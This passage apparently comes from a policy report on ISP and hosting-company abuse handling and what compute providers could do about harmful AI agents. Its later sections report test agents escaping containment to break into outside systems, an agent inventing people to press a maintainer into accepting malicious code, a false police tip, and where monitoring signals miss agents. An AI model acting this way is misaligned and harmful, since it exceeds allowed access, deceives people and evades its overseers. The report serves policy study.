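The European Union later funded the Advanced Cyber Defence Centre (ACDC), which collected infection data and helped set up national support centres modelled on Germany's. *Statistical evaluation of the impact of the Pilot* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2015) compared eight countries that had centres with 52 others. It used data on spam and four botnets, so its results do not depend on Conficker alone.

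The eight countries had about average infection rates. Italy had the third-highest rate of GameOver Zeus infections, at 324 addresses a day per million subscribers, while Germany had 24. Spain had one of the lower rates of GameOver Zeus but the second-highest rate of ZeroAccess, a botnet used for advertising fraud. Countries whose centres sent infection reports to ISPs did no better than countries whose centres mainly offered advice.

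Between 2011 and 2014, the average position of the eight countries barely changed for Conficker, Morto (another Windows worm) or spam. Most of the data showed infections falling in these countries, but they fell in other countries too.

Van Eeten and colleagues thought it was too early to judge the centres because most were new. This reason is weaker for Germany, whose centre had been running for almost five years. They suggested that the German centre reached too few people. It had handled more than 250,000 customer tickets in 54 months, or about 4,600 a month. If 1% of Germany's 29 million broadband subscribers had an infected computer, as Microsoft's data suggested, there were about 290,000 infections at any one time.

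In Spain, the centre's pilot with Telefónica, the largest ISP, notified about 1,450 new customers a month, compared with an estimated 126,300 infections nationwide. The Spanish comparison is somewhat unfair because the pilot could reach only Telefónica's customers. Both comparisons also compare monthly notices with the number of infections at one moment. But the gap is so large that correcting for either problem is unlikely to close it.

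The evaluation also found that ISPs in the same country often had similar infection rates, except in Germany and Belgium. The researchers had expected more variation, given their earlier results. They think ISPs copy one another, so a centre could have a large effect by persuading a few leading companies to act. This is plausible, but the rates could also be similar for other reasons, such as customers in the same country having similar software and habits.

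### The Dutch clearing house

AbuseHUB gathers infection data from many sources and passes it to its members, which serve over 90% of the Dutch broadband market. Nine ISPs founded it with the registry for .nl domains and the country's research network. Van Eeten and colleagues evaluated it for the economics ministry, which had helped pay for AbuseHUB.

Dutch ISPs were among the cleanest in the study. The Netherlands usually ranked between 50th and 60th out of 60 countries, where 60th is the cleanest, but it had ranked about as high before AbuseHUB was fully running. Infections fell slightly faster there than in similar countries, but this too began before AbuseHUB, and the researchers called the evidence of its effect inconclusive. A country already near the clean end of the ranking has little room to improve its rank, so a real drop in infections could easily fail to show.

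Comparisons within the Netherlands are more favourable. The main ISPs had about 80% of Dutch infections in 2010, while AbuseHUB's members had about 60% in the later data. The researchers concluded that members had improved faster than non-members. That may be right, but the two percentages come from different data and do not cover exactly the same networks. The companies that joined may also have already been working hardest on the problem.

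The evaluation states that countries with long-running schemes generally rank better than countries with new schemes or none. Its 2015 figures mostly do not support the second half of that claim. These figures are the average rank of the ISPs in each group, and again a higher number means fewer infections per subscriber.

| Source of data | Long-running scheme (6 countries) | Recent scheme (8) | No scheme (5) | Netherlands |
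|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conficker | 43 | 32 | 46 | 59 |
| Morto | 42 | 31 | 41 | 52 |
| GameOver Zeus, ordinary bots | 32 | 37 | 40 | 57 |
| GameOver Zeus, relay bots | 34 | 39 | 41 | 58 |
| Spam | 42 | 37 | 43 | 56 |
| ZeroAccess | 40 | 28 | 44 | 52 |

Countries with long-running schemes did better than those with recent ones in four of the six rows, but they beat the countries without a scheme only for Morto, and by a single place. The researchers chose the five countries without a scheme (Britain, the Czech Republic, Luxembourg, New Zealand and Norway) because their technical development was roughly similar. Groups this small cannot settle whether the schemes reduced infections.

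### Finland

Finland has the best record of any country in these studies. In the ACDC evaluation, it was the cleanest of 60 countries for GameOver Zeus, Conficker and spam, and second cleanest for Morto and ZeroAccess. It had 14 Conficker addresses a day per million subscribers, compared with 240 in Australia, 249 in Japan and 297 in Germany. Finnish ISPs were the only ones that consistently outperformed Dutch ISPs.

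Finland's national computer emergency response team, telecommunications regulator and main ISPs have worked together to notify infected customers and clean up their computers since 2005, according to Asghari and colleagues, or 2006, according to the ACDC evaluation. Finnish ISPs have also long run their own detection tools, so they do not rely entirely on outside abuse feeds. Because this system existed before Conficker, it could have limited the worm's spread as well as helped with the clean-up.

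The Delft researchers credit Finland's early and sustained effort for its low infection rates. Some of that credit is probably deserved, because wealth and technical development alone would not easily explain a rate about one-twentieth of Germany's. But Finland was already the cleanest country for Conficker in 2011, and none of these studies shows its infection rate before the policy began. They also do not separate the effect of notices from the effects of the ISPs' own detection and other differences between Finland and Germany.

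Australia also began sending ISPs infection reports in 2005, but it ranked between 26th and 52nd in the same evaluation, so an early start was not enough by itself. Australian ISPs could ignore the reports. If policy explains Finland's success, the most likely reason is that its ISPs acted on more of the infections they knew about, but this is an inference from two countries.

### Closing ports or cleaning up?

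By 2016 the main concern had moved from Windows computers to household devices. *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) tracked Mirai and its variants at 342 ISPs in 83 countries from January 2016 to May 2020. The study examined whether it helped more for ISPs to close the ports through which Mirai spreads or to be good at dealing with malware in general.

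The researchers could not observe what each ISP did, so they used indirect measures. Regular internet scans showed how many devices on each network answered on ports that Mirai attacks, such as those for Telnet. For general clean-up, they measured how far other infections had fallen between the first and second halves of the period. They then used a regression to estimate how each measure related to Mirai infections from 2018 to 2020, controlling for the ISP's size, its earlier infections and its country's technical development.

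More than three-quarters of the ISPs had fewer open Telnet and FTP ports over time, but this had no significant relationship with their Mirai infections. General clean-up was significantly associated with lower Mirai rates. The quarter of ISPs that had most reduced infections of other household devices had Mirai rates at least 48% lower than the quarter that had reduced them least. In the same comparison for other malware, mostly on Windows computers, Mirai rates were at least 29% lower.

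Noroozian and colleagues suggest that closing ports did little because newer variants of Mirai attacked other ports. They add that infections might have been even higher if the ports had stayed open. Closing ports may have worked very well in one case. In late 2017 a Mirai variant spread through unpatched devices on a Japanese ISP's network, and NICT alerted the company. By February 2018 infections had fallen sharply, as had the number of devices reachable by Telnet. The researchers could not confirm what the ISP had done, but the timing suggests it restricted access to Telnet.

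The 48% and 29% are correlations, and the ISPs' actual effect may be smaller. If customers replace old equipment, several kinds of infection may fall together without any action by the ISP. The researchers accept that they cannot separate the ISP's efforts from its customers'. Their results are consistent with the trials, in which quarantine helped to remove Mirai, but they do not independently prove that quarantine worked across hundreds of ISPs.

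### How strong trials can produce weak national results

A treatment can work well for the customers who receive it and still hardly reduce a country's total infections. In the Mirai trial, quarantine raised the share of clean customers by 18 percentage points, or by 34 points in a less reliable comparison with the business network. If this gain is d and the ISP quarantines a share c of all its infected customers, the gain across the whole network is c × d, assuming everyone else is unaffected.

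If an abuse feed lists 10% of infected customers and the ISP quarantines every customer listed, the gain across the network is 0.10 × 18 = 1.8 points, or 0.10 × 34 = 3.4 points with the larger estimate. The 10% is illustrative, but it is close to the share of infected customers that Dutch ISPs contacted in the early survey. The table also shows the gain at 1.6%, which is Germany's 4,600 monthly tickets divided by its estimated 290,000 infections.

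| Share of infected customers quarantined | Network gain if quarantine adds 18 points | Network gain if it adds 34 points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.6% | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 1.8 points | 3.4 points |
| 50% | 9 points | 17 points |
| 100% | 18 points | 34 points |

A gain of two or three points would be almost impossible to detect by comparing six countries with 56 others, especially when their infection rates differ a hundredfold for other reasons. The German figure is also generous, because a ticket usually meant advice, not quarantine. The true gain could be somewhat larger, though, because the calculation doesn't count the infections prevented when a device no longer infected with Mirai stops infecting others.

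The Conficker sinkholes recorded most of that botnet, so incomplete feeds cannot be the whole explanation. Efforts against Conficker must also have fallen short later, when ISPs decided whether to contact customers and customers decided whether to act. Two North American ISPs told Asghari and colleagues that some customers had repeatedly ignored their notices about Conficker and others were soon infected again.

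Some ISPs were also so cautious that they discarded most of their data. Van Eeten and colleagues report that Dutch ISPs at one stage acted only when two independent feeds identified the same customer. Different feeds overlap so little that an infected machine typically had less than a 1% chance of appearing in two at once, so this rule would have prevented action on more than 90% of the reports. The researchers thought it "errs too far on the side of caution" and wanted ISPs to study how often each feed was wrong before setting a new threshold. They judged the overall scale of Dutch clean-up "probably at least one order of magnitude too small".

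## How hosting companies handle reports of abuse

Hosting companies are a closer precedent for compute providers than ISPs are. Their customers rent servers, as the operators of AI agents do, and many are businesses, which the ISP in the Delft trials never quarantined. Hosting customers are also less likely to be innocent than an ISP's. The owner of an infected camera is almost always a victim, but a server that attacks strangers may belong to the attacker, to someone whose website criminals have hacked, or to a reseller who does not know what its clients are doing. The abuse desk, which receives and acts on reports of harmful activity, often cannot tell at first who is responsible.

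### From the report to the customer

Hosting companies receive abuse reports from attack victims, security companies and copyright holders. They also receive large numbers from software that sends reports automatically after a few failed logins. Amazon Web Services (AWS) accepts reports from anyone. According to its *Abuse reporting FAQs*, a report of an intrusion attempt should include the time and time zone, the source and destination IP addresses and ports, and log extracts.

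The exact time of the reported activity matters because a cloud address can pass from one customer to another. According to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*, the company identifies the customer partly by the address that was active at that time. It then forwards the report and any logs to the customer, but does not tell the reporter who the customer is. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, sends reports to the website's owner, or to the hosting company if the owner has not provided an abuse contact.

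Some hosts also look for abuse themselves. According to its *Digital Services Act* page, the German host Hetzner checks data about outgoing traffic for signs of scans and denial-of-service attacks, and contacts customers whose addresses appear on blocklists. A sample log in Hetzner's *Guideline for locked products* (2020) shows a server sending about 136,000 packets a second, almost all to one address, when the limit was 100,000. The log does not show which program sent them, and Hetzner tells customers to identify the program themselves because it has no software access to their servers.

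### Deadlines and disconnection

Abuse desks usually give the customer a chance to fix the problem first. AWS may block resources or suspend the account if the customer does not reply within 24 hours. Google Cloud customers group their servers and data into projects, and the company's *Project suspension guidelines* require a project's owner to fix a violation immediately. Hetzner sets a deadline and sends a reminder, and an employee checks the case before the company locks an IP address.

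| | AWS | Google Cloud | Hetzner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | 24 hours; customers can ask for longer | "Immediately" | A "reasonable" deadline, then a reminder |
| What the company cuts off | Only the offending resource, where possible | The whole project and everything running in it | Usually one IP address, sometimes the whole server |
| How the customer gets in to make repairs | Promises to fix the problem if AWS restores access | Submits an appeal | Connects from one approved address or through a remote console |

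The last row matters because customers cannot repair a server without access to it. Google Cloud tells customers to complete the repairs before they appeal, although a suspension removes their access to the project. In *No response to an appeal for a suspension of project*, Khaled_m (December 2025) wrote that Google had not answered an appeal for more than eight days and that the suspension made any corrective action impossible. Google promises on its help pages to answer within two business days, but someone replying in the same thread acknowledged that serious cases can take longer. Google also marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension, so an unresolved suspension eventually becomes irreversible.

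Hetzner's approach is the closest in hosting to a walled garden, since the owner can reach the server while it stays cut off from everyone else. Hetzner does not offer this access for every kind of lock. Another German host, netcup, switches a suspended server back on for an agreed maintenance window, but handles requests only on weekdays between 10:00 and 18:00.

False positives can harm many people besides the suspended customer. On 19 May 2026 an automated action by Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway, a company that runs other companies' software. The failure spread to all of Railway's customers, including those whose software ran elsewhere, because Railway's network depended on systems at Google (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026, *Incident Report*). Google restored access within seven minutes of an emergency request, according to Webhosting.today (2026), but the outage lasted about eight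 hours. The same action affected other accounts without warning, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details*. InfoQ (2026) noted that Google had given no public explanation.

### What happens to most reports

Most reports lead to no action. Worldstream, a Dutch company that rents out servers and leaves customers to manage them, received 8,265 notices in 2025 and acted on 1,642, or 20%, according to its *DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026). It acted on 23% of the 1,525 notices about network abuse, which covers attacks, scanning and malware.

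The low rate may reflect faulty or late notices rather than neglect of real abuse. By Worldstream's own classification, 35% of the notices it rejected concerned something that was not on its network, 46% lacked the information or evidence it needed, and 17% arrived after the content or service had gone. It judged the reported activity acceptable in only 3% of rejections. But Worldstream took no measures on its own initiative that year, so it acted only on abuse that someone else had noticed and documented well. It has a legal reason to respond to notices, since EU law protects it from liability only if it acts once it knows of illegal activity.

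Hosting companies can also take days to act on a report. Worldstream took a median of 48 hours, or 24 hours for the seven notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports EU law gives priority. Akamai, which delivers and hosts content for other companies, took five days on average in the first half of 2025, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Akamai can automatically restrict a customer's network access if the customer never replies, though staff always handle some categories by hand.

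In *Abuse mailboxes are increasingly no longer monitored*, Grobecker (July 2026) complained to other European network operators that hosts were replacing their abuse mailboxes with long web forms, which shut out automated reports. Michael Duffy replied that a better way of submitting reports would not help much, because attackers move in minutes and most abuse desks take hours or days. Serge Droz added that handling reports mainly benefits other people. ISPs had little incentive to clean up bots for the same reason.

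### Inside a host with a bad reputation

Companies choose what to publish in transparency reports. Dutch financial investigators obtained a less flattering record in September 2020, when they raided a hosting company that police and journalists had called "bulletproof", meaning that it ignored complaints. *Tickets to Hide*, the resulting study by Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, was published in February 2026. It covers 1.3 million abuse reports from August 2011 to September 2020 and does not name the company.

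The researchers searched the company's mailboxes and customer records for notifications to the clients responsible. They found 9,227, which they linked to 2.6% of the reports. Excluding copyright and trademark complaints, which made up 77% of all reports, the share was 9.7%.

| Type of abuse | Reports | Share leading to a notification | Median time to notify |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Child sexual abuse and other harmful material | 9,247 | 45.6% | 0 hours |
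| Spam | 40,118 | 19.0% | 34 hours |
| Botnet command servers and denial-of-service attacks | 9,480 | 11.1% | 28 hours |
| Malware, phishing and password guessing | 146,572 | 8.6% | 68 hours |
| Port scanning and comment spam | 68,546 | 3.9% | 47 hours |
| Copyright and trademarks | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 124 hours |

The company was more than twice as likely to pass on a report of spam as one of malware or phishing, although M3AAWG's guidance for hosts ranks spam as less serious. The main reason was Spamhaus, whose blocklists many mail systems use to reject messages. If a host ignores a listing, Spamhaus can extend it to neighbouring addresses and eventually to the whole network, so that innocent clients can no longer send email. In December 2011 the company admitted to a client that it had not cared about the first listings. It changed its mind after Spamhaus listed all of the company's addresses.

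The company notified clients of 60% of the spam reports and 84% of the botnet command server reports it received from Spamhaus. In the botnet cases, clients had six hours to fix the problem, and the company automatically suspended those who did not react.

The hosting company also responded to other threats to its business. It sent 93 notifications after complaints forwarded by Level 3, a company that exchanged traffic with it and could have cut it off. It looked for outgoing denial-of-service attacks itself because they disrupted service for other clients. The researchers found four clients that it had dropped for abuse, all because of these attacks. The notification rate for child sexual abuse material rose to 66% in 2019 and 85% in 2020, as the Dutch government put more pressure on bad hosts and the company opened a website for takedown requests.

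Reports from people who could not harm the company usually had no effect. At least 57,562 reports came from Fail2Ban, a program that can send complaints automatically after repeated failed logins, and these rarely led to a notification. One operator of a decoy system sent 30,467 reports of comment spam and never received a response.

Bijmans and colleagues infer that the company did as little as it could and acted mainly to limit damage to its business. The evidence fits this well, except that the company also passed on 72% of phishing reports from Netcraft, a takedown service. The study doesn't describe Netcraft as having comparable power to punish the company. However, Netcraft checks its reports carefully and includes detailed evidence, which makes them easier to act on. Spamhaus's reports may also have been better than average, so the figures cannot fully separate the effect of fearing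 the reporter from the effect of the report's quality.

The rates are also limited because a notification does not show that the client stopped, and some reports had probably disappeared from the mailboxes before the raid. The researchers are very reluctant to generalise from one disreputable company.

### Does the sender's reputation matter?

*Increasing the Impact of Voluntary Action Against Cybercrime* (Çetin, 2020) describes an experiment that tested whether the sender of an abuse report affects clean-up. Hosting companies received similar notices, sent under different names, about legitimate websites that criminals had broken into and used for phishing. The notices significantly increased clean-up compared with sending nothing, but it made no significant difference whether they came from an individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation.

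Some notices linked to clean-up instructions, and sites recovered faster when the host had opened the instructions, perhaps partly because conscientious hosts are more likely to read them. In a separate experiment on vulnerable servers, Çetin found no evidence that a link demonstrating the flaw persuaded more recipients to fix it. A more basic obstacle was the lack of a good way to get the information to the people affected.

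The result on reputation seems to conflict with the 2026 study, in which the choice of reporter appeared to matter enormously. The most likely explanation is that a good reputation does not give a reporter power over a host. A host may respect a university more than a stranger, but neither can block its clients' email. The hosts' incentives also differed. The owner of a hacked website normally wants it cleaned, so a host helps its customer by passing on the notice. The Dutch company risked losing a paying client whenever it enforced its rules. A careful report may therefore be enough when the customer is a victim, but a host that profits from the abuse may need to face a penalty.

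### Bulletproof hosting

A bulletproof host knowingly rents servers to criminals and ignores or obstructs complaints, for instance by demanding onerous paperwork before it takes anything down. These hosts are hard to identify from outside. Researchers have treated brief use of internet addresses as a warning sign, because a host may keep changing addresses to escape blocklists. At the company that Bijmans and colleagues studied, 43% of address announcements lasted less than half a year, compared with 47% to 81% at three reputable Dutch hosts. The company also acted on some complaints, so Bijmans and colleagues think outside measurements alone cannot justify the "bulletproof" label.

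Bulletproof hosts are also hard to block. In November 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, including agencies in five other countries, published *Bulletproof Defense*. It warns that these hosts increasingly resell servers from legitimate companies, which may not know it, so blocking a whole network can cut off innocent customers. A bulletproof host can also get a new network number within two to five business days and move its addresses there, which defeats a block on the old number.

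The agencies therefore recommend narrower measures:

- ISPs and other defenders should block addresses that they are highly confident are malicious, record why, and give anyone wrongly blocked a quick way to complain.
- ISPs should verify new customers' identities, and check that they can send messages from their contact details as well as receive them.
- ISPs should agree on a code of conduct. They might block a network's malicious addresses for 90 days, then ask the responsible provider to confirm that the abusers have gone, and repeat the block if nothing has changed.

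### Where the abuse goes

CISA hopes that this pressure will force criminals to use legitimate hosts, which respond to complaints. A duty that worked only on legitimate hosts would instead push them toward hosts that ignore complaints. Someone who rents a server to attack others, whether directly or through an AI agent, has a strong reason to look for a lenient host. Botnet clean-up differs in this respect, because the owner of an infected camera does not want the infection and so has no reason to look for a lenient ISP.

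In December 2014 the Dutch company told a reseller that it wanted to stop hosting cybercrime and switched off all the reseller's servers, but after some negotiation business continued as before. When football's Premier League complained about illegal streams, the company asked the client for permission to move the server to an address that was "more offshore".

Neither the advice nor the Dutch study measures how much abuse moves elsewhere when a host becomes stricter, but it is unlikely that all of it does. The owner of a hacked server will not change hosts to protect the hacker, and an attacker who moves loses time and may end up on addresses that others already block. A duty on willing companies can therefore still reduce harm, though it will probably reduce abuse from hacked customers' servers more than abuse by determined attackers.

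Hosting companies that are unwilling to act on abuse reports need pressure from the businesses and institutions they depend on. The small host Advin Servers suspends a server if the customer has not answered a complaint within 24 hours because, it says, the companies that lend it IP addresses require action within a set time. In Grobecker's thread, Denis Walker proposed that members of RIPE, the organisation through which European networks obtain their addresses, could ultimately lose their registration if they refused to deal with systematic abuse. Another participant supported the idea but expected it to fail, as earlier attempts had. Even if it passed, an owner could try to return under a new name. The Dutch host had already changed its name several times and moved its registration to the Seychelles, and it was still in business in 2025.

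## What a compute provider can see, and what the agent incidents of 2026 showed

When a rented server attacks strangers, the hosting company at least knows which machine to switch off. With an AI agent, it can be harder to tell what to switch off, because the program that carries out its actions and the model that chooses them may run at different companies.

### Three ways to run an agent

Many agents are fairly small programs that call a large model over the internet. The program sends the task and the results so far to the model's developer, the model returns the next action, and the program carries it out. The developer can therefore read the agent's instructions and proposed actions, and can stop the agent by refusing the next call. If the program runs on a server rented from a compute provider, the provider sees much less, but it can switch off the server.

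An operator can instead rent AI chips and run an open model, which anyone can download. The model's developer then sees nothing. Operators can have good reasons for wanting this privacy. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, used an open model on its own infrastructure to investigate an attack in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

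If the program runs on the user's own computer, no compute provider hosts it. If it calls a hosted model, the model's developer can still read the calls and refuse them. If the model also runs on the user's computer, the ISP is the main company that can still act, with roughly the same powers it has over an infected camera.

| Arrangement | Who can identify the operator | Who can observe the agent | Who can stop it |
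|---|---|---|---|
| Program calls a model hosted by its developer | The developer; also the compute provider, if the program runs on a rented server | The developer sees instructions and proposed actions; the compute provider sees traffic and resource use | The developer, by refusing calls; the compute provider, by stopping the server |
| Openly available model on rented chips | The compute provider | The compute provider, but only traffic and resource use | The compute provider |
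| Program on the user's own computer | The ISP; also the developer, if the model is hosted | The ISP sees traffic; the developer of a hosted model sees instructions and proposed actions | The ISP, by restricting the connection; the developer of a hosted model, by refusing calls |

These entries are inferences from how each arrangement works, not measurements of what companies do. They suggest that a duty on compute providers would matter most for open models on rented chips, where usually no other company can both identify the operator and stop the agent. Another reason, given in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), is that retraining an open model can remove its built-in safeguards, but controls that the platform applies from outside can survive.

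### Accounts, bills and encrypted traffic

A compute provider knows more about its customer than about what the customer's programs are doing. It has an account name, a means of payment and a record of which machines the customer rented and when. Ansari cites proposals that compute providers should verify customers' identities and keep records, much as banks do, but these were mainly about large customers who train models in long computing jobs. Checking identities is harder when software sends a model huge numbers of small requests, and a reseller's account may hide the real operator.

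Even a company with full control of its model may lack the records it needs to cut off only some users. In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

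Bills can reveal a sudden jump in computing use, but a customer launching a successful product would produce the same jump. Network traffic is more informative because the provider can see which addresses a server contacts, when, and how much data it sends. Hetzner detects scans and floods this way. Encryption usually hides the content, so a server submitting a false statement through a web form looks much like a server submitting a true one.

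A provider could sometimes learn more by examining a customer's disk or memory. Doing so routinely would expose the confidential data of innocent customers, and many businesses would refuse to rent on those terms. Ansari observes that monitoring individual requests to a model raises stronger privacy objections than monitoring training runs, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

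The technology is less ready than it may look. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring running models, verifying claims about them or enforcing rules on them, and found that fifteen were based on technology already in commercial use. The rating shows that the technology is in use somewhere, but not that it would work as regulation. It also assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that the user has limited skills. Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

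### Proposed signs of a runaway agent

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) rates twelve possible signs of an AI system operating outside human control by how feasible they are to monitor and how much they would reveal. It draws on published research and interviews with 14 experts. A compute provider would be well placed to look for four of the signs.

| Sign | Feasibility for outsiders | Value for detection |
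|---|---|---|
| Traffic to companies that host AI models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copying across infrastructure | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
| Statistical patterns in the infrastructure, such as favoured domains | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low, because it is easy to imitate |

Most of the other signs concern what an agent writes or what is in public records. Bollinger and colleagues rate user-published transcripts of an AI system's manipulative or disobedient behaviour as high on both measures, but a compute provider can see these no more easily than anyone else can.

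Their experts had most confidence in watching traffic to the companies that host models, on the argument that a highly capable agent must send every step of its reasoning through one of a few cloud providers. That is reasonable for agents that call hosted models, but an agent running an open model on rented chips doesn't need to call one. Many ordinary businesses also call hosted models all day, so a compute provider could tell from the traffic that a server runs AI software, but not whether that software has gone wrong.

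Some harmful agents would show no outward sign. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at AWS that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The agent was working as designed, and anyone monitoring it for unexpected connections would probably have found none.

Bollinger and colleagues noted in June 2026 that nobody had tested these signs on real incidents of lost control, because there were no confirmed ones. Three organisations disclosed relevant incidents within seven weeks of publication. These incidents provide a first check on who notices a misbehaving agent, although most happened in tests with some safeguards switched off.

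### Hugging Face stopped an intruder it could not identify

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark left the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were trying to do better on the test. Perez, citing an outside investigation, puts the number of agents at about 1,200, of which about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI's staff had earlier chances to stop the agents. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the benchmark, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, responders discovered that the agents had also taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses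 it had found. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, partly over a weekend. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and it discovered the intrusion when this system connected several separate signals. The company closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. When it announced the intrusion on 16 July, it still did not know which model had been used, or whether that model was hosted or open.

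Hugging Face could therefore protect itself without identifying the operator, but it could not stop the agents at their source. On 19 July, agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact before they realised that they were dealing with the same agents. On 17 July, OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about unrelated activity led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that this was how OpenAI realised it was looking at the same incident.

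OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. An ordinary abuse report might have been quicker, because Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. But Hugging Face's staff may not have known what the name meant until the companies compared findings.

### What the companies in between knew

The agents also used other companies' services. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that they had used four accounts on four services. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. They also used several public websites that let anyone post text or capture images of web pages. OpenAI said it would notify the service owners, so some of them probably first learned of the activity from OpenAI.

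Modal, a cloud company that runs its customers' code, was one of the companies involved. A customer had left an application open to the internet, and OpenAI's agents used it as a base for the attack. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* stresses that the agents did not breach Modal's platform or affect other customers. It does not mention when Modal learned of the activity or whether it suspended anything. An unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the customer was connected with the project behind the benchmark.

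Modal would have had trouble spotting the problem because the customer had built the application to run code from strangers. Like the owner of an infected camera, the customer had left something exposed and an outsider had misused it. Suspending the application would have cut off one of the agents' routes, but it would also have penalized a customer that had not meant to harm anyone.

Another company, which OpenAI does not name, stored files for the agents in a user's account from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI says its own staff identified the account and began a process to preserve the public files and remove them.

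Each host seems to have held only a small part of the evidence, a difficulty Beckman had described with botnet traffic. A duty limited to harm a provider could recognise on its own servers would probably have achieved little here, but a duty to act quickly on a well-documented report from Hugging Face or OpenAI could have achieved more.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident later that month. Its *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

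In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

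A compute provider might also have noticed the Tor traffic, which is often recognisable even though its content is encrypted. But Tor has many lawful users, and a provider could not have opened the agent's records, as AISI did, to find out what it was doing. The alert came from general monitoring. AISI had no system for watching the agents while they worked, and now plans to add one.

AISI told GitHub what had happened before publishing its report. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken its terms, and worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. GitHub also suspended the account the agent had created, according to an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Notifying users went further than a host's usual suspension, and GitHub could do it because the operator had come forward with detailed records.

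### Anthropic's late discoveries

Anthropic found its own incidents only when it reviewed records of past tests. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to a letter to the company from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Lowenstein Sandler reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs. It found three cases in which models had got into the systems of outside organisations, and none of those organisations had noticed. The earliest case, from April, had gone undetected for about three months.

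In October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases from both tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and bypassing limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

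In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model was supposed to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported the incident. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

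No compute provider could reasonably have caught the false tip, because the only outside sign was one form sent to a public website. Anthropic could have, because it ran both the model and the task. It has since built a more direct control for one kind of misbehaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Only a company that sees each proposed action can intervene this early, so a provider renting out chips would need access to the customer's agent to do the same.

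None of these accounts describes a hosting company noticing an agent first. Hosts may sometimes do so, but most of the accounts come from operators who examined their own records and chose to publish, so a host that quietly suspended a customer's agent would not appear among them. Although these operators could read everything their agents had done, two of the three took from over a week to several months to notice that the agents had broken into other people's systems. A provider with only traffic records would usually find such break-ins harder to detect.

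### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez started with some 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI and kept 1,213. In about 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, Perez also recorded whether the legal authority or the technical means to stop the system was missing. The gap was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for AI agents.

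Two language models from different laboratories independently coded the incidents under rules Perez had set in advance. Using two models reduces the effect of errors peculiar to one, but both could make the same mistake, for example by recording that nobody intervened because a news story did not mention it. Reported incidents are also not a random sample, and some harms are over before anyone could stop them, so the 80% is not the rate at which attempts to stop AI systems fail.

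A compute provider can always switch off a server, but Perez argues that this may leave an agent running elsewhere, because control over it is divided among many companies. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, Modal could have closed one customer's application and Hugging Face could have removed the agents from its own machines, but only OpenAI could stop the runs.

### How agents differ from bots

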